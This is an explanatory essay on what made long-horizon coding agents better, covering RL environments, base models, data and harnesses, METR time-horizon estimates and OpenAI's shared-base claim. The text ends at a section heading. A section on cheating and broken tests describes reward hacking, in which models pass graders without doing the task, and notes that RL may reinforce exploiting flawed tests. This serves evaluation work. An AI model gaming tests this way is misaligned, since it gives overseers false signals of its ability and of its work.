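# What made long-horizon coding agents better: reinforcement learning environments and the rival explanations

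## How a coding agent is trained, and the explanations on offer

A long-horizon coding agent is a language model that uses many successive tool calls to work on software tasks that would take a person hours or more. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result, usually without human input between steps. In early 2024, language models could complete coding tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By 2026 they could complete tasks that take many hours, and published capability measurements show that progress sped up during 2024.

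In those two years, AI companies trained models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They also built stronger underlying models, gathered new kinds of training data, wrote better software around the models and let them compute for longer on each task. Researchers disagree about which of these changes improved coding agents most, partly because companies usually made them together.

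### What the agent does

Suppose a programmer asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to "fix the bug in the auth module", the part of a program that handles logins. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model opens several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a problem that an automatic style checker reports and runs the tests one last time before committing the change.

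Each of these steps is a tool call. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The harness also manages permissions and controls when the loop ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle. One request can set off many rounds of model output and tool calls, and the loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message to the user. OpenAI notes that the main product is often the changed files rather than that message.

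The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the research team at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, puts the process in symbols. The agent receives a task prompt $x$. At step $i$ it samples an action $a_i$ from

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, h_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$ and $h_i$ is the history so far: every earlier action, together with what the tools returned. Every step therefore depends on all the earlier ones. A wrong guess at step 5 is still in the record that the model reads at step 150.

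Fixing some bugs takes much more than reading code, editing it and running a test. In one task from Cursor's internal benchmark, a user complains that a program ended with a failure message even though its second and third attempts at a job succeeded. The user points to the code that retries the job. The agent has to compare that code with production logs, ignore their unrelated warnings, and work out that a build tool mistranslated one declaration in the code, so that the error from an early attempt persisted into the later ones.

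### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the broadest data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large corpus, which teaches it a lot about code but very little about working as an agent. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives two reasons. Pretraining corpora contain almost no records of agents at work, and developers usually pretrain on sequences of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to save computation. A whole code repository, or the full history of changes to it, often takes up tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

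Midtraining continues next-token prediction on selected data. NVIDIA's team used sequences of 256,000 tokens and trained on up to 500 billion tokens. About 41% of their mixture came from pull requests (proposed code changes and the discussion around them) and 20% from whole repositories. Another 20% was replayed from the original pretraining data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. Agent trajectories, which record the text, tool calls and tool outputs of past attempts, were another 10%. Commit histories, build logs and other long documents made up the rest. In the trajectories, the team computed the training loss only on what the agent wrote, so the model learned to issue commands but not to predict their output.

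The model at this point, before anyone has trained it on chosen demonstrations or by RL, is the base model. (Some technical reports use the phrase for the model before midtraining, which matters when two reports seem to disagree about whether "the base model" changed.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate chosen examples, which for coding agents are mostly successful trajectories. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work and their own experience as evidence that a very long SFT stage can reduce what the model later gains from RL. They give this as one reason for moving some of the learning into midtraining.

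RL is the last stage, and together with SFT it makes up post-training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes older forms of RL for language models as single-step decision problems, in which the model sees one prompt, writes one response and receives one reward. An agent acts over many steps, sees only part of the state of the world, changes that state through its actions, and may not receive a reward until the end.

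That kind of training needs an environment for the agent to act in. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), written with the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the usual arrangement for code. The environment supplies an operating system, tools and a repository frozen at a particular commit. The task consists of an instruction, such as "fix this bug", and a grader, such as a set of tests that currently fail. After the agent has finished, the grader runs the tests and returns a score. Builders can make such tasks in bulk from public repositories, but much of the difficulty is in preventing reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader without doing the job.

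Real pipelines are less tidy than this sequence. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers started the larger model, Super, from an earlier NVIDIA model and trained it on 1 trillion tokens to match the token probabilities of a bigger model. This is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another, usually stronger, model. They then pretrained Super on another 100 billion tokens, a tenth of it text in Indian languages and the rest from the previous data mixture. Next they used 35 billion tokens to extend the context length and 65.4 billion for software-engineering midtraining. The midtraining made the model worse at handling very long inputs, so they trained it on 9 billion more tokens to repair this. After that they ran SFT in two stages, RL with automatic graders and RL from human feedback, then trained several specialist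 models and distilled them into one.

### One reinforcement learning update

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Each complete attempt is a rollout. Say the model makes eight rollouts on one bug, and the grader gives 1 to an attempt that passes the tests and 0 to one that fails. Two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus that mean:

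$$A_{\text{pass}} = 1 - 0.25 = +0.75, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = 0 - 0.25 = -0.25.$$

Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens the model wrote in the two passing rollouts more likely and those in the six failing rollouts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 equals 6 × 0.25. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this is true for every group.

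The standard formula, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reproduces, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example, that deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Cursor's researchers leave out this division, so their advantages are exactly +0.75 and −0.25. If all eight rollouts are equally correct and differ only in some trivial matter of style, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns that difference into a large training signal.

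In Cursor's setup, every token the model produces in a rollout gets the same final reward, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a successful rollout along with the step that solved the problem. It takes many rollouts for useful steps to show up more often than useless ones among the successes.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed care so much about difficulty. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a true pass rate of 2%, a group of eight has no successes about 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power), while a group of 64 has none about 27% of the time.

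Long tasks make the shortage worse, because one small error can invalidate hours of otherwise sound work. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the files and the agent's context after every turn, so that new attempts can start from a promising intermediate point instead of from the beginning. Even with such methods, RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

### Four explanations

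**Reinforcement learning on environments.** In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis take a strong form of this view, writing that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute." Their main evidence is that OpenAI, by their account, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If they are right about the shared base, eighteen months of improvement came from post-training. But post-training includes SFT as well as RL, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

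**Better base models.** This is almost always offered as only a partial explanation. Kourabi and Patel grant that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from scaling up pretraining. Another version of the claim is that a better base model gives RL more to work with. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents further training of the base model as a way to raise its knowledge and "latent coding ability", which RL then turns into performance. Cursor's research team tested this by giving versions of a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then SFT on a small dataset and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

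**New data.** In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit clever methods with gains that came from datasets. For example, the open model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, an older open model, but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets aimed more closely at the abilities people measure. He says this is a judgement from experience and that he has no detailed evidence. Distillation also counts as new data, since a stronger model generates the data.

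He proposes training old and new recipes on old and new data to see where the gains appear. An experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, later did something similar for pretraining. Improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computation, and improvements in the model recipe to a 3.7-fold increase. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, and the benchmarks were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. The experimenters also say that many of the gains of the last two years came from RL, which they did not study.

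**Harness and run-time computation.** On this account, much of the improvement happens after training has ended. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues for the role of computation by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that RL had taught to reason at length, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumes was its starting point. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored 6 percentage points higher at the same output length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. The same method gives 63% on a benchmark of science questions and 92% on one of competition mathematics, but none of the three tests involves a coding agent.

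Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* defines inference scaling as gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of human work. This distinction matters for long tasks because a job that takes a person eight hours will use more tokens than a ten-minute job, just as it takes more of the person's time. A chart of rising token use per task therefore doesn't show inference scaling by itself.

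Anthropic noted in a January 2025 post that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, scores the whole agent, including its harness, and not just the model. Outside developers had greatly raised scores by improving the harness around an unchanged model. Extra computation can also raise scores without changing the model. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA ran several agents in parallel and had them check their own work, which raised Super's score from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks.

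### Environments without reinforcement learning

A company that buys RL environments can use them for more than reinforcement learning. Once an agent has solved a task in an environment, the recording of that attempt is text, and developers can train on text at any stage of training.

The 18 people in Barber and Denain's survey, who worked at environment startups and at small and large AI laboratories, described RL as the main use of environments. They also described SFT on trajectories that solve the task, and reusing successful RL trajectories in midtraining. SFT is less demanding than RL because one good trajectory is enough, whereas RL needs several attempts with different outcomes and a grader that can tell them apart. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT than in RL, because a very large RL pipeline is hard to obtain and adding data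 to an SFT mixture is easy. Sellers often cannot tell how their customers use the environments. Another founder, asked how much buyers were generating model solutions as opposed to running RL, thought the question would be pretty hard to answer.

Other sources also describe reusing trajectories as training data. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories keep the logs of earlier runs and feed them back into midtraining. NVIDIA's team used its highest-quality trajectories for SFT and the remainder, more than a million, for midtraining. *MLExpert* (2026) mentions SWE-Gym, a project that trained coding agents on trajectories collected from executable environments. A gain from that kind of training is evidence that environments are useful, but it isn't evidence for or against the usefulness of RL.

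Barber and Denain note that RL on most mathematics problems needs no environment in this sense, because the model uses no tools and a program only has to check the answer.

Even heavy spending on environments does not settle which explanation is right, because Millidge counts custom environments as data, while Kourabi and Patel count them as part of scaling RL. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to hold the environments fixed and vary the training method, for example by imitating successful trajectories in one run and doing RL on the same tasks in another.

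### Why credit may not divide

Even with perfect information, we might not be able to make a claim like "RL caused 60% of the improvement". The invented scores below show the percentage of tasks that an agent solves under four combinations of training.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 10 | 30 |
| Better base model | 15 | 50 |

The total gain is 40 points, and RL's share can correctly be calculated as either 35 or 20, depending on whether the base model or RL is counted first. If the base model is counted first, it raises the score from 10 to 15, and RL adds the remaining 35 points to reach 50. If RL is counted first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the base model adds the remaining 20.

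The trouble comes from the bottom right cell, which is 15 points higher than the 35 (10 + 5 + 20) it would be if the two changes simply added up. Those 15 points appear only when both changes are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Without them, the order of the changes would make no difference.

One way to divide them is to use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used this method to divide progress in image recognition among computation, data and algorithms. Here it gives RL 27.5 points and the base model 12.5. This is a reasonable convention, but the single figure for RL hides the range from 20 to 35, and a different convention would give a different figure.

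This matters less when the causes interact only weakly. In the grid of recipes and datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a statistical model that only adds the effects of recipe and dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, and some of the remainder is noise. Credit for pretraining gains at that scale can therefore be divided fairly cleanly between the two.

There is less reason to expect that of base models and RL, because a model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If a base model solves a certain kind of task once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight rollouts contain no success. At a pass rate of one in ten, only 43% do, so the model can learn far more from the same RL run, on the same environments and at the same cost. Millidge thinks RL began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward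 by default.

Ord's percentages have the same problem. He credits 28 points to longer reasoning, but he also says the model could gain them only because RL had taught it to use such a long chain of thought productively. The points could therefore be credited to either RL or longer reasoning.

Few studies measure the interaction directly. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training, with total computation held equal. This is good evidence that some of the budget belongs in midtraining. But the study compares two ways of spending the same budget, and measuring an interaction requires all four cells of a table like the one above. When a company changes its base model and its RL together and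 publishes only one score before and one after, it discloses only the equivalent of the table's 10 and 50. RL could account for nearly all of the improvement between those scores, or very little of it.

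## The acceleration of 2024 in the capability measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes widely shared estimates of how long a software task AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

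Several analyses find that this growth sped up during 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If the speed-up began with these models, that would be evidence that it was caused by RL, which teaches models to reason this way, or by the extra computation they use at run time. If it began months earlier, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

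### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR then runs a model in a harness six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

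The next step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. If $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $t$ is the length of a task, the curve can take the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. $\beta$ controls how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent with a horizon of 4 hours and $\beta = 0.7$ has a 67% chance of success on a two-hour task and 33% on an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% at about one hour, so its 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

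A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

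The human times also come from people who had never seen the code before, working on METR's self-contained tasks. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

### From minutes to hours

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows some of the revised values. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

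| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
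| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the January values are slightly out of date. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Ramez Naam gives that model's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

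The estimates become less certain as the time horizons get longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just 5 of those; the other 26 times are estimates. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, the central estimate for the previous model, so the measurement is compatible with anything from no progress to a twelvefold rise.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals tended to get the hardest tasks, a bias that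 remains untested.

Changing the task set has a larger effect. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's on the old set and is 91 times as long on the new one. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days with the old set and 89 with the new. Since 2019, it is about 196 days with either set, although METR did not retest the models from before 2023.

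*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

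Ordinary work inside AI companies is also harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so the October agents did better on these tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. The length of tasks that agents can complete is therefore also growing outside METR's suite, but it is much shorter there. OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while Opus 4.6 had reached that success rate on METR's tasks of about 12 hours eight months earlier.

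### Cheating, broken tests and leaked answers

Programs score METR's tasks, which makes reward hacking possible. METR searches for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious attempts and rescore them where necessary. When METR revised its task set, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was too easy to reward-hack.

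Any cheating that gets past these checks lengthens the measured horizon. RL reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so more RL may make a model better at exploiting flawed tests as well as at programming. Undetected cheating would then make RL look more useful than it is.

Broken tests can hide progress. Suppose the tests for 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer would score 80. As agents that solve the tasks legitimately approach 80, their scores flatten even if their abilities keep growing. An agent that scores 90 has probably memorised the expected answers or gamed the tests.

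Leaked answers have the opposite effect. SWE-bench takes its bug reports from public open-source projects, so the published fixes can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks. A new model could solve 50 unaided, but its training data contained the answers to 15 others, so it scores 65. Only 10 points of the 25-point gain come from better programming. If the developer also used much more RL on the new model, an outsider might credit RL with all 25.

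Newer models usually have more recent training data, so leakage tends to grow over time and can look like an acceleration. METR keeps its tasks private, and when it tests open models it only uses hosting companies that agree not to retain its data. This makes leakage a weaker explanation for METR's trend than for scores on a public benchmark. Private tasks can still have confusing instructions and faulty scoring.

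### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

An upward bend in a chart may just reflect a few unusual models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether assuming an acceleration would have helped predict later results.

The analysis used four measures of capability. The first was METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. The second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for classification problems.

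To put models that had taken different mathematics tests on one scale, the researchers gave model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model then earns more credit for a hard question than for an easy one.

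The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was a pair of unrelated lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a straight line that could bend at one date. The other five curved upwards: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

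To compare the curves, they used expanding-window validation. For METR's data, they fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and checked its predictions for later models. Then they added the next model, refitted the curves and checked again. They chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months, so a flexible curve that fits the old data closely still scores badly if it predicts new models poorly.

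On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index), two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the smooth upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The two-line fit also used information that the smooth curves did not, namely which new models were reasoning models.

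WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such tight limits. If better base models alone had driven the acceleration, we might expect some of it to appear here, so its absence is mild evidence against that explanation. The result does little to separate RL from run-time computation, because the benchmark also restricts how much an agent can do at run time. The evidence is limited because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

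Epoch AI warns against treating "reasoning" as the cause. More RL, more run-time computation and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and where companies worked hardest to improve their models. RL would produce that pattern, but so would buying better data for the same subjects.

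### The date of the break

An independent analyst tried to narrow down the cause of the acceleration by dating it. The analyst compared a straight line with a line that bends once, using METR's horizons for the leading models. The bent line scored better even after a penalty for its additional parameters. The bend fell in February or March 2024, more than six months before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

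A reader with experience of this kind of regression replied that the position of such a bend is often unstable. The analyst then refitted the line to many random subsets of the data, with these results:

| Percentile of the estimated break | Decimal year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
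| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

Even the latest of these dates is four months before o1-preview's release. But dropping models at random only tests how much the answer depends on which models are included, and doesn't account for the large error in each model's estimated horizon. The latest date also falls within days of GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024, so that model's low score may largely determine the date.

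Other estimates differ. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, just after o1-preview. For its own index, the ECI, it found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The leading ECI score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.6). It then reached 132.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, 135.2 with o1-preview in September and 142.3 with the full o1 in December. The rise to Gemini 1.5 Pro came before any reasoning model, but the intervals for Claude 3 Opus (118 to 131) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (125 to 134) overlap widely.

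Some of the sharpness of the bend may come from METR's scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how hard the tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

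The leading models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2024. In the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon grew only from 3.5 to 5 minutes. Over the next nine months it rose to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every 82 days. The horizon would have risen fast on the flat stretch even if the underlying improvement had been modest. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, well past that stretch, it doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than in 2024 but much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days. So the acceleration doesn't look like an artefact of the scale, although the scale probably made its beginning look more abrupt than it was.

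An early break would not rule out RL either. Another reply pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time, and that people suspected Anthropic had trained it with RL on code. It and its October successor did about as well as o1 on such tasks without long reasoning. A break in April is compatible with a June release, because the break is where two fitted lines meet, and the first model on the new line can come later. But people were guessing from the model's behaviour that it had been trained with RL. Other replies proposed cleaner training data, or a growing share of software engineering in the data, and the date fits those explanations just as well.

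The analyst later fitted separate lines to models with and without built-in reasoning, this time including models that were not the best of their day. The lines fit well enough that the analyst took them as evidence that reasoning explained the acceleration after all, while noting that companies might have expanded RL at the same time. The same data can therefore support either a break in early 2024 or a split between two kinds of model, and neither reading isolates the effect of RL.

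### Better environments and the trend since 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that even a steady trend can hide a large contribution from RL environments. He was answering people who expected progress to jump once the environments improved, because they thought companies had greatly increased the computation used for RL but had trained on poor environments.

Greenblatt thought that companies had already been improving their reinforcement learning environments. He expected that better environments had driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included their effect. He argued that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without such advances, the trend would slow. When a company moves staff and money into environments,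 it takes them from other work that was probably almost as productive.

He still expected environments to matter a great deal, though probably not more than anything else. He thought progress could speed up if companies had got very little out of good environments so far, but he saw little public evidence for this. AI systems might also start to build environments for their own training, which he thought could eventually speed up progress, but he expected the effect to come gradually.

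If Greenblatt is right, the absence of a jump is little evidence about whether environments matter. To measure their contribution, we would need to know how fast agents would have improved without them, which we can't learn from a trend line. His estimate of their role in 2024 and 2025 was a judgement about what companies were doing, and the chart doesn't confirm or refute it.

His forecast that progress would stay near the trend is easier to check. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If the horizon had grown from Opus 4.5's level at METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would have reached about 9.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. At a doubling time of 196 days, it would have reached about 7 hours. The estimate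 for Opus 4.6 is higher than both figures, but both are well within its uncertainty interval.

Later evidence from Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the company's unreleased models as well as its public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research.

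That is well above trend, but it is one company's result on its own index. The public record is less clear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

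None of this shows that the acceleration came from a sudden improvement in environments, the cause Greenblatt's opponents had predicted. If AI systems caused it, they may have done so partly by building better environments, the exception Greenblatt had allowed for. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

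## OpenAI from o1 to GPT-6: how much came after pretraining

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI kept one pretrained model through several releases in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, better pretraining can't explain any improvement between those releases, so comparing them comes closer to separating the causes of progress than a trend line does. The releases would also be the strongest evidence from a closed laboratory that RL can turn the same underlying model into a much better coding agent.

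### The argument from a shared base model

Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o, and that the gains came from "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone." They state the shared base as fact but name no source, so it is an analysts' claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

With METR's time horizons for GPT-4o (5 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), the argument goes like this:

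1. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o.
2. GPT-5's time horizon is about 43 times as long as GPT-4o's.
3. Pretraining that two models share can't explain a difference between them.
4. So the 43-fold increase came from something other than pretraining.
5. The main thing OpenAI changed was RL, so RL caused most of the increase.

This is open to doubt because the models may not all have had the same base, and OpenAI changed other things besides RL. For example, GPT-5 can use more computation at run time by reasoning at length before it acts, which GPT-4o was not built to do. As with Ord's percentages, the gain from longer reasoning could be credited to RL or to the extra computation.

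In an earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote that OpenAI made o1 by doing RL on GPT-4o, and that the largest gains came in subjects where answers are easy to check. They also noted that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o many times since its first release. "The GPT-4o base model" could therefore mean several different models.

### Knowledge cut-offs and midtraining

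A model's knowledge cut-off is the date when its training data ends. If a later model has a later cut-off, the developer must have trained it on newer text, either in a new pretraining run or by midtraining the old pretrained model.

| Model | Release | Knowledge cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio and Realtime | October 2024 to June 2025 | October 1, 2023 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, updated | January 2025 | June 2024 |
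| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | October 1, 2023 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | June 1, 2024 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 30, 2024 |

Most of these dates come from a list that OpenAI publishes for developers. The date for the updated GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's release notes, as quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024*. The date for GPT-5 comes from Koog's *GPT5*, a page of third-party software documentation.

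The release notes list GPT-4o's earlier knowledge cut-off as November 2023, a month later than the developer list gives for the audio models. In January 2025, OpenAI updated the cut-off to a date about seven months later without renaming the model. RL on coding or mathematics problems would not normally teach a model seven months of world events. Kourabi and Patel themselves attribute OpenAI models' newer cut-offs to continued midtraining.

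If GPT-5 did start from GPT-4o's original pretraining, OpenAI later added about a year of newer text, which could have involved a lot of midtraining. Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens of midtraining, compared with 1 trillion for a recent Meta code model and a tenth to a twentieth as much in the largest of NVIDIA's midtraining experiments. If their estimate is right, midtraining could change a model's coding ability a great deal before RL begins. If "base model" means the model after midtraining, OpenAI's base model changed during this period even if its pretraining did not.

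The cut-off dates don't confirm or refute the shared pretraining, because models with different bases can share a cut-off and one base can have several cut-offs. GPT-4.5, for example, has the same cut-off as GPT-4o's audio models, but it was a separate and much larger project. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. It also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the company had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no single one had enough computing power.

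### How RL can feed midtraining

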